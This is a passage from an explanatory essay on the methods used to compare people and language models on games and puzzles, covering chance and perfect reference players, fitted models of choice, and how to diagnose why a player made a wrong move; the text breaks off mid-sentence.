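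Both groups were people working with a model, so the result doesn't show how either model compares with a person working alone. But the same measure would work for that comparison. Researchers can record progress throughout and report how long each side takes to reach the same outcome, instead of choosing one deadline. In Haunted House, they could plot the share of players who have escaped after 10, 20 and 30 moves, with a separate line for each side.

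### Two designs that treat both sides alike

Researchers can either use only first attempts or give both sides the same number of games and the same chance to learn. For Haunted House, the two designs might look like this:

| | First attempts only | Equal repeats |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 people play one game each | 40 people play five games each |
| Model | 100 fresh copies play one game each | 40 fresh copies play five games each, and the harness gives each copy the record of its earlier games |
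| Layouts | 20 layouts, with five people and five copies on each | A new layout for every game, in random order |
| What it measures | How well each side handles an unfamiliar game | The same, plus how quickly each side improves |

In the design with repeats, researchers should compare first games with first games and fifth games with fifth games. They should also state whether the harness gives the model a complete record of earlier games or a summary. People remember the lessons of an earlier game better than its exact moves, so a complete record may give the model an advantage, but giving it nothing would be a much larger handicap.

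Both designs use many layouts because some are harder than others, such as those where the ghost is next to the starting room. Suppose the share of people who escape varies between layouts with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. If 98 people all played one randomly chosen layout, the 95% interval for their success rate across all layouts would be about 31 points either way. Testing a thousand people on that layout would narrow it only to about 30 points, while spreading the original 98 over 20 layouts would narrow it to about 11. If people and models play the same layouts, some of this uncertainty cancels out when their success rates are compared, unless a layout is hard for one and easy for the other.

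The analysis should then treat players and layouts as separate sources of variation. A common choice is a mixed-effects model, which for these designs could be

ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* × *M* + *c* × *G* + *d* × *M* × *G* + player effect + layout effect

Here *p* is the chance of escaping, *M* is 1 for the language model and 0 for a person, and *G* is the number of games already played. The logarithm keeps *p* between 0 and 1. *b* measures the gap between the model and people in the first game, *c* measures how quickly people improve, and *d* measures how much faster or slower the model improves than people do. The player effect accounts for differences in skill between people, and the layout effect accounts for differences in difficulty between houses. If the researchers only have first attempts, *G* is always zero and they can't separate a person's ability from luck, so they would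 leave out *c*, *d* and the player effect.

A simpler method is to draw random samples of whole players and whole layouts from the data, recalculate the gap each time, and see how much it varies. Kelly and colleagues did this with their question families. Treating GPT-6.2 Astra's 3,264 answers as independent would give a margin of error of about 0.5 points on its one-try score, but resampling whole families gave 1.5 points.

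Neither method lets researchers generalize from one model to language models as a whole. That requires a sample of models, and seven is a small sample, especially if several come from the same company.

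## Adding a random player and a perfect player

We can't interpret a success rate without knowing the score expected by chance. On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing gives 25%. The chance level of a game is harder to work out because it depends on where the dangers are and how many moves the rules allow. Researchers can measure it by adding a random player, a program that picks its legal moves at random. They can also add a perfect player, which always makes the move with the best expected result given the information available at that point. Its score shows how much failure is due to bad luck that no player could avoid.

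### What chance achieves in Haunted House

In a house this small, we can calculate the random player's chance of success exactly. Suppose the ghost stays in A1, the key is in B2, and there is no limit on moves. To succeed, the player must reach B2 and then C1 without entering A1.

Let *p*(room) be the probability of reaching the key before the ghost from that room. It is 1 in B2 and 0 in A1. Everywhere else it is the average over the neighbouring rooms, because the random player is equally likely to go to each of them:

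- *p*(C1) = (*p*(B1) + *p*(C2)) ÷ 2
- *p*(B1) = (0 + 1 + *p*(C1)) ÷ 3
- *p*(C2) = (*p*(C1) + 1 + *p*(C3)) ÷ 3
- *p*(C3) = (*p*(C2) + *p*(B3)) ÷ 2

The house is symmetrical about the diagonal from A1 to C3, so *p*(B3) = *p*(C2), and therefore *p*(C3) = *p*(C2) too. The third equation then gives *p*(C2) = (1 + *p*(C1)) ÷ 2. Substituting this and the second equation into the first gives *p*(C1) = 5/12 × (1 + *p*(C1)), so *p*(C1) = 5/7.

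On the way back, the random player starts from B2, in the middle of the house. A1 and C1 are mirror images from there, so the player reaches C1 before A1 half the time. The random player therefore escapes with probability 5/7 × 1/2 = 5/14, or about 36%.

Now put the ghost in B2 and the key in A3, the corner opposite the start. The two ways round the house are mirror images, so we only need one of them:

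- *p*(C1) = *p*(B1)
- *p*(B1) = (*p*(C1) + *p*(A1) + 0) ÷ 3, so *p*(A1) = 2 × *p*(B1)
- *p*(A1) = (*p*(B1) + *p*(A2)) ÷ 2, so *p*(A2) = 3 × *p*(B1)
- *p*(A2) = (*p*(A1) + 0 + 1) ÷ 3, so 9 × *p*(B1) = 2 × *p*(B1) + 1

This gives *p*(C1) = 1/7. By symmetry, the way back also succeeds with probability 1/7, so the random player escapes with probability 1/49, or about 2%.

| | Ghost in A1, key in B2 | Ghost in B2, key in A3 |
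|---|---|---|
| Random player's success rate | 35.7% | 2.0% |
| Escapes expected by chance in 98 plays (people had 31) | 35 | 2 |
| Escapes expected by chance in 140 attempts (models had 1) | 50 | 3 |

In the layout with the ghost in A1, a random player would escape about a third of the time, so people's 31.6% would be no better than chance and the models' 0.7% would be far worse. A model that almost never escapes must be doing something consistently harmful. It might always turn left from B1 into the ghost, or walk back and forth between two rooms until the experimenter stops it.

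With the ghost in B2, people would escape far more often than chance. The models' single escape would be consistent with random play, which would produce one escape or none in 140 attempts about 22% of the time.

We don't know which of these layouts is closer to the real one, because neither the README for *Haunted House* nor the abstract gives the positions of the ghost and the key. The game's other messages, a ghost that moves, or a limit on moves could also change these figures. If players had only the minimum number of moves needed to fetch the key and return, the random player's success rate would fall from 36% to 5.6% in one layout and from 2% to 0.3% in the other.

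### Averaging over every layout

If researchers use many layouts, they need the average chance level. There are 56 ways to put a ghost and a key in different rooms other than C1. Over these 56 layouts, the same method gives the random player an average success rate of 22.9%. The rate for a single layout ranges from 1.4% (ghost in B1, key in A1) to 55% (ghost in A3, key in B1 or C2).

The perfect player escapes in 87.5% of games if all the layouts are equally likely. It can't do better because the first move is a blind choice between B1 and C2, and the ghost is in the chosen room one time in eight. After that, a careful player can always use the clues to locate the ghost without taking another risk.

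A simple way to combine the two reference scores is to ask how far a player has come from chance to perfection:

(player's score − chance score) ÷ (perfect score − chance score)

If the people in Study 1 had played randomly chosen layouts, they would have come (31.6 − 22.9) ÷ (87.5 − 22.9), or 13%, of the way from the random player to the perfect player. In the layout with the ghost in B2 and the key in A3, which the perfect player always solves, the figure would be 30%. With the ghost in A1 and the key in B2, it would be slightly negative.

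The perfect player differs from an oracle, which knows where everything is. An oracle would escape from Haunted House every time, but nobody should expect that of a person or a model that has to make the first move without knowing where anything is.

Beating the random player doesn't prove that a player used the messages. A player could ignore them and walk once round the outer rooms, through B1, A1, A2, A3, B3, C3 and C2 and back to C1. If the ghost is in B2, this route always finds the key and escapes, while the random player usually fails. Over all 56 layouts, the route works only one time in eight, which is worse than random play. Varying the layout therefore keeps researchers from mistaking a lucky route for skill. They can also run the game with the messages switched off to see how much worse people and models do without them.

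### How ARC-AGI-3 screened out luck

Game developers can also use a random player to check the game itself. In 2025 ARC Prize reported that a few early games for ARC-AGI-3 "could be brute-forced without reasoning". It added random play to the checks that later games had to pass.

In *ARC-AGI-3*, a program first played up to 50,000 random moves in each game to catch levels a player could win by accident. To pass the next test, a game could not have any level after the opening tutorial beaten in a longer run of a million random moves. Another million random moves served mainly to find crashes and other faults.

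The developers also had a program map each level, with points for the game's states and lines for the moves between them. When two sequences of moves lead to the same state, the program merges them to keep the map manageable. It then uses the map to calculate the probability that random play wins the level, or to put bounds on that probability if the map is too large to finish. ARC Prize's limit on this probability was 1 in 10,000.

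Tutorial levels can exceed this limit. In one public game, random play wins the first level once in 355 tries. ARC Prize accepts this because tutorial levels are meant to show the player how the game responds.

Luck of this kind adds almost nothing to the official score. Each game has at least six levels, so the first is worth at most 1/21 of the total, and winning it once in 355 tries adds at most 0.013% on average. If the private games have similar tutorials, even the 0.5% that Claude Opus 4.6 scored at launch was well above chance.

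The screening only covers players that press buttons blindly. A program that remembers which states it has visited and always tries something new could still get through a level without understanding it. The program would usually need many moves, which the squared penalty in the score is meant to punish.

### Four buttons

Both reference players' scores are easy to calculate in the four-button task of Guiomar and colleagues. One button turns red 90% of the time, and each of the others turns red or green with equal probability. The player presses buttons for two to 15 rounds, seeing one colour per press. The game covers up to three of the buttons in each round. The presses themselves earn nothing, and at the end the player says which button is biased.

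A random player names the right button 25% of the time. A perfect player updates the probability that each button is the biased one after every press, and names the most likely button at the end. Suppose it presses button A first and gets red. Red is 1.8 times as likely from the biased button as from any other (0.9 ÷ 0.5), so the probability that A is biased rises from 25% to 37.5%. Green is only a fifth as likely from the biased button as from any other (0.1 ÷ 0.5), so it would have lowered the probability to 6.25%.

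The perfect player also has to decide what to press. Guiomar and colleagues solved this exactly by working backwards from the final answer through all 490,314 possible records of presses and colours. With their settings, the best plan is to press whichever uncovered button currently looks most likely to be biased. In some versions with a weaker bias or fewer covered buttons, this plan is slightly worse than the best one.

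Even the perfect player is often wrong, because the colours can mislead it. It succeeds in 41.7% of games with two presses and 83.4% of games with 15, for an average of 67.8%. The 46 people who completed the study played 100 games each in a live competition and succeeded about 61% of the time. That is 84% of the way from chance to perfect play, a better result than it would seem if a perfect score were assumed to be 100%. Individual success rates ranged from roughly 37% to 77%, and some of the highest must include good luck, because each person played only 100 games.

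### Bad evidence or bad conclusions

A player can fail this task by pressing uninformative buttons or by misreading the colours. To separate the two, Guiomar and colleagues kept the evidence each player collected but let the perfect player draw the conclusion from it. If this combination scores less than a fully perfect player, the difference comes from the player's choice of evidence. Any further drop to the player's real score comes from how the player used that evidence.

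| | People | Eight reasoning models, average |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect evidence and perfect conclusion | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| Player's own evidence, perfect conclusion | 66.5% | 62.9% |
| Player's own evidence and own conclusion | 60.8% | 60.0% |
| Lost through choice of evidence | 1.5 points | 5.1 points |
| Lost through use of evidence | 5.8 points | 2.9 points |

The eight models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are from 2025 and were run with reasoning set high. Their average success was almost the same as people's, but they had different strengths. People chose what to press nearly perfectly but lost points in the final decision. Six of the models used their evidence significantly better than people did, and the other two did about as well. All eight lost more than people through their choice of evidence, though for Gemini 2.5 Pro the difference was too small to rule out chance.

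A loss of 5.1 points is more serious than it looks, because even careless pressing loses few points. With little reasoning, GPT-5 pressed buttons almost without regard to the colours it had seen, and lost only 7.3 points this way. Random presses still reveal quite a lot if a perfect player then draws the conclusion. By this measure, the reasoning models were closer to careless pressing than to people.

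The same caution applies to the finding that extended reasoning improves how models use evidence more than how they choose it. Reasoning cut the loss from using evidence badly by 10.9 points and the loss from choosing it badly by 3.0 points, but the first loss was much larger to begin with. In proportion, the gap is smaller but still clear, since the first loss fell by about four fifths and the second by a little over a third.

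Too little reasoning doesn't explain the weaker result either. With reasoning set to high, the open model gpt-oss-20b wrote about 8,000 to 12,000 reasoning tokens for each press but only 2,000 to 5,000 for the final answer.

The tests that compare people with models treat the 4,600 human games as independent, although they come from only 46 people. People choose evidence better than the average model, probably by too wide a margin for this to matter, but some of the closer comparisons with single models could change.

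### A fitted model of play

The split into two losses shows where a player went wrong, but not how. A player might misuse evidence by forgetting it, answering erratically, or preferring one button regardless of the colours. Guiomar and colleagues therefore wrote a formula for how an imperfect player might choose, and adjusted its numbers until it predicted each player's choices as well as possible.

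For a player with a perfect memory, the formula for the final answer amounts to this:

chance of choosing a button = *b* × *p*^κ ÷ (the sum of *b* × *p*^κ over all four buttons)

Here *p* is the probability, given the evidence, that the button is the biased one. The number *b* is the player's fixed preference for that button, and κ (kappa) measures how strongly the player's choices depend on the evidence. Researchers call this a softmax rule and usually write it with exponentials.

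Suppose the evidence gives the four buttons probabilities of 50%, 30%, 10% and 10%, and the player has no preference among them. Different values of κ then produce these choices:

| κ | 50% button | 30% button | Each 10% button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignores the evidence) | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 1 (chooses in proportion) | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| 1.7 (the value fitted to people) | 65% | 27% | 4% |
| 10.5 (the value fitted to the perfect player) | 99.5% | 0.5% | almost 0% |

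Another number, β (beta), models memory by changing how much each press counts. If β is zero, every press counts fully. If β is positive, the player is forgetful, and the weight of a press from *d* rounds ago is multiplied by e^(−β*d*). The value fitted to people was 0.081, so a press from ten rounds ago counted a little less than half as much as the latest one. If β is negative, the player is stubborn and early presses count most.

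The clearest case of stubbornness is gpt-oss-20b with its reasoning set low. Its β was −2.3, so the second press had only a tenth of the weight of the first. Guiomar and colleagues reproduce a game that fits this pattern, in which button C turned red five times and green twice over 15 rounds, while button A turned red three times and green once. The model wrote that it had seen C twice, both times red, and answered C. That was true of the first two rounds but left out the other 13. The biased button was A, which had a 44% probability by the calculation above, compared with 29% for C.

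With high reasoning, the same model listed every round, worked out the share of reds for each button (75% against 71%), and correctly chose A. Its method differed slightly from the perfect player's, because a rule based only on shares would prefer a button that turned red on its single press to one that turned red on eight of nine presses. The perfect player would strongly favour the second button.

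Some models also had large fixed preferences, while people's were slight. With low reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash was about 25 times as likely to press A as D when nothing else distinguished the two. Extended reasoning reduced this preference but did not remove it.

### Telling noise from consistent error

An erratic player and one who repeats the same mistake can have the same success rate. We can distinguish them with the formula, as an invented example shows. Each player plays 200 games with two buttons, A and B. Given the evidence, A is 80% likely to be right in half of the games, and B is 80% likely to be right in the other half.

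| | Evidence favours A | Evidence favours B | Fitted κ | Fitted preference for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic player | Picks A 70 times in 100 | Picks B 70 times in 100 | 0.6 | None |
| Biased player | Picks A 95 times in 100 | Picks B 45 times in 100 | 1.0 | 4.8 to 1 |

Both players follow the evidence in 140 games out of 200, so each has an expected accuracy of 62%. The erratic player mistakenly chooses A as often as B, while nearly all of the biased player's mistakes are choices of A when the evidence favours B.

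With two buttons, the formula sets the odds of choosing A equal to *b* × (the odds that A is right)^κ, where *b* is now the preference for A over B. When the evidence favours A, the odds that A is right are 4 to 1. The biased player then chooses A 95 times and B 5 times, so 19 = *b* × 4^κ. When the evidence favours B, the player still chooses A 55 times out of 100, so 1.22 = *b* ÷ 4^κ. Multiplying the two equations gives *b* = 4.8, and dividing one by the other gives κ = 1.0. So the biased player responds to the evidence more sharply than the erratic one. Helping the biased player remember the evidence would do little, because the problem is a preference for A.

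### When different explanations fit equally well

The calculation works only because the evidence favours A in some games and the other button in others. If it had favoured A in every game, we would have just one equation, 19 = *b* × 4^κ, with many solutions. The player might have no preference and a κ of 2.1, or a preference for A of nearly five to one and a κ of 1. Or they might ignore the evidence completely and choose A 19 times out of 20 because they like it. All of these predict the same choices, so more data of the same kind would not tell them apart.

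Haunted House has this problem if everyone plays one layout. Suppose the ghost is always in A1, and a player in B1 goes down to B2. The player may have worked out that B2 is safe, or may just tend to go down. To tell which, the researchers need other layouts in which going down is a mistake. Guiomar and colleagues covered some buttons for a similar reason. If a player's favourite button is unavailable, their next choice helps show whether they were following the evidence or repeating a habit.

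When κ is close to zero, a player's choices are almost the same whatever the player remembers, so very different values of the memory parameter β fit about equally well. Guiomar and colleagues therefore advise caution about the memory values of models that play almost at random. These values don't show that a model is forgetful or stubborn.

Researchers can check for these problems before they interpret any numbers by generating artificial games from the formula with known values, fitting the formula to those games, and seeing whether they get the same values back. Guiomar and colleagues did this and recovered the values. They also tested the formula on games it had not been fitted to, where it predicted every player better than a simple count of how often that player chose each button.

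The perfect player provides another check, because we know exactly how it chooses. Its fitted β was −0.004, which is correct to within rounding error. But the fit also gave it a clear tendency to repeat its last press, which is not part of its rule. The button that looks best is often the one it has just pressed, and the formula seems to count some of this repetition as habit. A similar fitted tendency in a person or a model is therefore weak evidence of habit.

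### Fitting programs to rock-paper-scissors

A formula can only describe the kinds of error that its designers thought of. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, had a computer search for both a description of play and the numbers in it. They used existing data from 411 people who played rock-paper-scissors against simple programs, or bots, for 300 rounds at a time. They had four language models play the same 15 bots, with instructions based on those given to people.

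Each bot has a weakness. Some follow a fixed pattern 90% of the time, such as playing whatever beats the opponent's last move. Others look for patterns in the opponent's moves and try to exploit them. A player who moves at random wins a third of the rounds against any bot. Wang and colleagues compared people and models with this chance level and with an oracle that knows the bot's rule. The people and models had to discover the rule first, so they could not match the oracle's score in the early rounds.

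Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 beat the bots with fixed patterns more often than people did. They found the patterns much sooner, although people who kept playing eventually reached a similar win rate. People and models were all close to chance against the most complicated of these bots. People were also close to chance against the next two most complicated, but the three stronger models did better. The fourth model, the open gpt-oss-120b, won less often as the games went on, perhaps because it could not use the longer history. Wang and colleagues contrast these results with a 2024 study by Fan and colleagues, in which GPT-3.5 did no better than chance in a similar ten-round game.

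To describe how each side played, the researchers used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. The starting program gave each move a probability of one third. Programs were scored on their simplicity and on how well they predicted moves in games they had not been fitted to.

Many programs, some far more complicated than others, predicted a player's moves almost equally well. Wang and colleagues therefore chose the simplest one whose predictions were within a small margin of the best. This rule is reasonable, but a different margin could have selected a different program, and with it a different explanation of the player's moves. Wang and colleagues describe the programs as hypotheses about how people or models decide.

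All the selected programs learn which of their own moves have paid off and try to predict the opponent. They differ in what they record about the opponent:

- The program for people counts how often the opponent has played rock, paper and scissors.
- The programs for the two Gemini models count how often each move has followed each other move, which takes a table of nine numbers.
- The program for GPT-5.1 uses a table of 27.

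Against a bot that plays rock, paper and scissors in a fixed cycle, the simple count shows one third of each, so it can't predict the next move. The table of nine shows that paper always follows rock, which fits the stronger models' faster start. The program for people can also learn to exploit a cycle, because it learns which replies work after each combination of moves. It learns this more slowly, which could explain why people caught up.

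The program for people describes an average over hundreds of players, while each model's program describes one model playing many times. If some people look for cycles and others look for repeated moves, a single program fitted to all of them may be simpler than any one person's method. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their programs ignore individual differences, and they expect expert players to track their opponents in more detail. Fitting a separate program to each person would test this, but 300 rounds from one player may not be enough to choose between programs that fit almost equally well even on the full data.

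## Deciding whether a wrong move was random or illogical

Fitting a formula to a player's choices takes many games. When each person plays only one short game, researchers usually read the record and label the moves instead. *Haunted House* did this in Study 2 and found random and illogical moves more often in models than in people. The abstract doesn't define "random" or "illogical", give a rate for either group, or specify whether the 29 people in Study 2 were among the 98 in Study 1.

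We therefore know that the two groups played differently, but not what the models did wrong. A reader can't tell from "random and illogical" whether the models forgot warnings or ignored them, and those problems need different remedies.

### Two separate claims

An illogical move conflicts with the clues, and anyone with the rules and the record of the game can check for that conflict. A random move is one the player picked without regard to the clues, and a single move can't show that the player did this.

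Suppose a player in B1 steps into A1. B1 has three doors, so a player who picks at random goes to A1 a third of the time, while one who always turns left goes there every time. The step is weak evidence of the habit, because it is only three times as likely from a player who always turns left. If the player faced the same position five times and went to A1 every time, the evidence for the habit over random choice would be 243 to 1.

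A random choice can also be logical. A player who has narrowed the ghost's location to two equally likely rooms, and can't learn more, may as well toss a coin. A player who always turns left isn't choosing randomly, but is ignoring the clues and will eventually walk into a ghost they could have located.

*VideoGameBench* (2025), which tests models on popular video games, includes a good example of an error that was consistent rather than random. Llama 4 Maverick wrote that it should move down to a door and leave the room. It then pressed "down" repeatedly without lining its character up with the door, although it had noted earlier that the door was to the bottom left. It never left the screen.

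### Labelling moves from the possible layouts

In Haunted House, a program can check most moves against the clues without any human judgement:

1. List every layout that the rules allow. At the start there are 56.
2. After each message, cross out the layouts in which the game would have given a different one. The possible layouts are those that remain.
3. For each room that the player could enter next, work out the share of possible layouts that put the ghost there.
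4. Check whether the player could get the missing information by a safe route.
5. Label the move by what the clues showed at the time, not by what happened next.

The program first sets aside illegal moves. A contradicted move is a legal move that the clues already show to be a mistake, such as entering a room that has the ghost in every possible layout. An avoidable gamble is a risky move made when a safe one would have supplied the missing information, so the blind first move of the game doesn't count. A wasted move is safe but gives the player no information or progress.

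Suppose the player moves from C1 to B1 and sees "There's a ghost and a key nearby", one of the messages in the README for *Haunted House*. B1 connects to A1, B2 and C1. C1 is empty, so the ghost is in either A1 or B2 and the key is in the other, which leaves two of the 56 layouts.

C2 is certainly safe, and visiting it will show the player where the ghost is. If the ghost is in B2, the player will see a ghost warning in C2. If the ghost is in A1, the key is in B2, and the player will see nothing, because the game never announces a key without a ghost. But B1 and C2 touch only at a corner, so the player has to go back through C1 to reach C2.

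| Where the player is | Move | Label |
|---|---|---|
| B1, after the message | C2 | Illegal, because it is diagonal |
| B1, after the message | A1 or B2 | Avoidable gamble with a 50% risk |
| B1, after the message | C1 | Best move, if the player goes on to C2 |
| C1, on the way back | B1 again, without visiting C2 | Wasted |
| C2, after silence | B2 | Best move, which collects the key |
| B1 again, after silence in C2 | A1 | Contradicted |

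The step back to C1 starts the only route certain to succeed, even though it looks aimless. Researchers need to see the next move before they can label it properly. A player who goes on to C2 has a plan, but one who walks back and forth between C1 and B1 probably doesn't.

The last row shows a much worse mistake than the gamble. The player has to walk away from the key, which is in a room next to C2, and return through C1 and B1 to the one room that must contain the ghost.

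The fifth step of the procedure matters because gambles often succeed. A player who steps from B1 into A1 finds the key half the time and can then escape in four moves, while the careful route takes six or eight. Researchers who look only at players who lost will miss the half of these gambles that succeeded.

The labels also depend on the goal. If the rules allowed only five moves, the gamble would be the best choice, because the careful route would take more than five. Both the player and whoever labels the moves need to know about such a limit.

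### Measuring information, and why one move ahead is not enough

Larger games have too many possible layouts to list, so Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025) used a sample in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*. They had people and models play a version of Battleship in which a "Captain" looks for ships hidden on an eight-by-eight board. On each turn, the Captain either fires at a square or asks a yes-or-no question to a partner who can see the whole board. The researchers' program keeps a sample of boards that fit what the Captain has seen and gives more weight to those that agree with the partner's answers.

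They then measure how much a question should reduce the Captain's uncertainty. If the answers are always correct and the probability of "yes" is *p*, the expected information in bits is

−*p* × log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) × log₂(1 − *p*)

This is one bit when "yes" and "no" are equally likely, and zero when the Captain could already work out the answer. The researchers' version allows for wrong answers, since the human partners were right only 92.5% of the time. The expected value was zero for 18.5% of the questions asked by Llama-4-Scout and 14.6% of those asked by GPT-4o, two weaker models. People and GPT-5 rarely asked such questions.

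In Battleship, asking a question that yields no information is good evidence of a mistake, because the Captain can ask about any part of the board at any time. Judging moves by the information they yield is misleading in Haunted House. Stepping from B1 to C1 yields zero bits, because the player already knows what is there. Stepping into A1 yields a full bit, because the player is certain to learn where the ghost is, but half the time the player learns this by meeting it. Anyone who uses this measure in a game with movement has to look at least two moves ahead and account for the danger of getting the information.

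Better questions alone also did little for the weaker models. When a program picked the most informative of several questions a model proposed, overall targeting scores rose by only 0.02 to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores rose reliably only when the program also used the possible boards to choose where to fire. So gathering information and using it need separate labels here too.

### When exploration looks like a mistake

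Some moves look pointless because the player is running an experiment. *Assessing Logical Puzzle Solving in Large Language Models* (2023), a study of Minesweeper, treated some actions as invalid because they were logically ungrounded and didn't advance the game. This is reasonable in a game with known rules, but when players have to discover the rules, doing nothing or starting again may be the most useful move.

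*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and models explore, using AutumnBench, a set of 43 small grid worlds with hidden rules. Players first explore a world without any goal and can reset it whenever they like. They then do a task, such as predicting a hidden part of the grid or noticing that a rule has changed. The researchers recruited 517 people and used the 80th-percentile result on each problem as the human score. By that generous standard, people scored 90.2%, while Claude Opus 4.6, the best model tested, scored 39.9%.

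In one trace, Claude Sonnet 4 explored a world with a single blue cell but never tried the useful action, which was waiting. It tried the arrow keys and various clicks, and wrote detailed notes on how each key moved the cell. In the test phase, the cell moved even when nobody pressed anything, so at least some of the movement the model had attributed to the keys may have happened by itself.

Warrier and colleagues report that resets made up 12.5% of people's *distinct* actions and waiting another 12.5%, while the two combined made up less than 7% for every model. Clicks on two different cells count as two distinct actions, but pressing "up" ten times counts as one. Twenty resets would therefore seem to count the same as a single reset, so the 12.5% figure doesn't measure how often people reset.

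Another problem with the waiting figure is that it counts people's pauses to think as waits, whether or not they meant to wait. The world kept moving on their screens at three to eight steps per second, and the software recorded a wait whenever they pressed nothing. Models had to choose to wait.

Players' moves around each reset are better evidence of experimenting. Someone who resets to test an idea should repeat most of their earlier moves and change one thing. The researchers compared the moves just before and just after each reset and found the longest series that appeared in both in the same order, allowing for gaps. If a player presses left, left, up, click before a reset and left, left, down, click after it, the shared series is left, left, click, which is three of the four moves, or 0.75. People averaged 0.64, and the models averaged between 0.19 and 0.36.

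The automatic waits may have inflated this figure too, because the researchers left them in the sequences. Two stretches in which a person mostly watched the screen would match closely even if the person was not testing an idea. Counting only key presses and clicks would show how much of the gap remains. The researchers call the link between resets and testing ideas a hypothesis, and write that an experiment would be needed to establish that resetting helps people learn. One such experiment would remove the reset button for a random half of the players.

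### Finding the cause of a bad move

Even a clearly contradicted move can have several causes. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, distinguish a wrong belief about the situation, a preference for the wrong outcome, and a failure to act on what the player believes and wants. To measure the last of these, they calculate

belief–action gap = expected value of the best move − expected value of the move made

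where both values depend on the player's own beliefs and preferences, not on the true state of the game.

In Haunted House, the same move from B1 into A1 can have different gaps for different players. If value is the chance of escape, a player who knows that the ghost is equally likely to be in A1 or B2 has a gap of 50 percentage points, since the safe route always works. A player who is convinced that the ghost is in B2 has a gap of zero because A1 looks safe to them, so their mistake is in the belief. A player who only wants to finish quickly may also have no gap, because entering A1 is the fastest way to end the game.

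The gap therefore requires some knowledge of what the player believes, and researchers can get this by testing specific explanations:

| Possible cause | What it would look like | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Misread rule | The player expects the game to announce a key on its own | Ask what silence means, explain the rule and replay the position |
| Forgotten clue | The player no longer knows what the message in B1 was | Restate all the messages and replay the position |
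| Wrong map | The player thinks B1 has a door to C2 | Ask which rooms are next to each other |
| Carelessness | The player knows the right move but slips | Replay the position several times and see whether the mistake recurs |
| Exploration | The player wants to find out what a room or command does | Ask before the move what they hope to learn, and check whether they use it later |

The misread rule in the table can make sensible players seem to play badly. After the message in B1, they know that both A1 and B2 are occupied. When they then see nothing in C2, they conclude that B2 is empty, because they think the game would have mentioned a key. No layout fits both conclusions, so they may well guess. The researcher will then record a contradicted move, even though the player reasoned correctly from a wrong rule.

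Researchers can easily replay a position with a model by giving 30 fresh copies the same history up to B1 and recording where each one goes. If the copies choose evenly among the three rooms, random play is a reasonable description. If 29 go to A1, the model has a habit or a false belief. If 15 go to A1 and 15 to B2, the model has probably understood that the key is in one of them and missed the safe alternative. A player choosing evenly among all three rooms would avoid C1 in all 30 replays only about five times in a million.

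People remember the position, so researchers need to disguise it. They can mirror it, because the house is symmetrical about the diagonal through C1. If the player goes to C2 first and sees the same message, the ghost and the key are in B2 and C3, and B1 is the room to check. The player needs the same reasoning but can't just repeat an earlier answer.

Restating the clues also shows the player that they are important, so a fair test gives a second group a reminder of similar length that contains nothing useful, such as the size of the house. If only the real clues help, forgetting is a plausible cause. Researchers can also check whether mistakes become more common as the relevant message gets older. PsyPost's *Researchers are using Dungeons & Dragons to find the breaking points of major AI models* reports that models in a role-playing game made more errors about characters' health and positions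 as the history grew longer.

Asking about the map is one of the oldest of these tests of language models. In *Can Large Language Models Play Text Games Well?* (2023), the researchers walked ChatGPT through 70 steps of *Zork*, then asked where some moves would lead and how to get from one place to another. By then, the researchers could draw the map themselves. In one answer, ChatGPT placed a "trophy room" west of the living room, but *Zork* has only a trophy case, which is in the living room.

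Such questions may improve a player's later moves by making the player think about the map. With a model, researchers can avoid this by asking a separate copy that won't continue the game, as Okcu and colleagues did. With people, researchers can ask at the end of the game or question only a random half of the players.

A player can correctly answer a question about the game and still make a move that looks as though they didn't know the answer. Okcu and colleagues asked the open model gpt-oss-20b to find a key, open a door and reach a goal in a small grid that it could see in full. In three examples, the model correctly reported a wall in one direction and still chose to walk into it. The researchers picked these examples as illustrations, so they don't show how common the problem is.

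### What written and spoken reasons can show

Many models write out their reasoning before each move, and this sometimes reveals the cause of a mistake. For example, if a model writes that the message in B1 mentioned only a ghost, we have good evidence that it lost part of the clue. But the written reasoning can also be correct even when the move is wrong.

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) scored a model's calculations and its choices separately. The model had to choose repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs, using a standard method that favours options with high average payoffs or few previous tries. It wrote out the calculation before each choice, and 89% of these calculations pointed to the right option. The researchers then sorted the choices into the best option, the best of those already tried, and anything else. If they had scored only the choices, some of the bad ones would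 have looked like calculation errors.

Written reasoning may also continue long after the choice is settled. Okcu and colleagues interrupted gpt-oss-20b at many points in its reasoning and made it choose a move immediately. In the typical decision, the chosen move stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. When the text eventually included an explicit choice, the move had nearly always settled earlier, typically by more than 500 tokens. Some of the later text may justify a move that was already chosen.

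The model's changes of mind also did not usually follow corrected beliefs. The researchers compared its preferred move with its answers to six questions about its situation. The preferred move changed 682 times, but at least one answer switched between right and wrong in only 14 of those changes. In 161 cases the model switched from a good move to a bad one, and in 66 of those all six answers stayed correct.

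The text still affects the model's choice of move. When the researchers gave the model one position and the beginning of its reasoning about another, it usually preferred the move that went with that reasoning. Adding one sentence in favour of its second choice also changed its preference in most cases, even when it had been more than 95% confident in its first. A neutral sentence did so only about 10% of the time.

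Researchers can use this to test an explanation. If a model in Haunted House writes that silence in C2 makes A1 safe, they can correct that sentence and let the model continue. If the model still enters A1, the sentence probably wasn't the main cause of the move. If it chooses a different move, the result is less conclusive, because a confident sentence can change a model's move even when the sentence is false.

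Human explanations have similar limits. If a person says "I'm just guessing" before entering A1, that is useful evidence that the gamble was deliberate. When asked about the move ten minutes later, they may invent a reason, particularly if they have since met the ghost. Having people speak during the game avoids this problem, but they leave a lot out and may not explain quick or habitual moves at all.

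### Right answers for unintended reasons

Explanations are also useful when the player succeeds. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, studied 480 grid puzzles similar to the original ARC puzzles but simpler, each of them built around one concept such as "inside" or "above". People and models had to produce the final grid and state the rule they had used. The researchers sorted the rules into three groups:

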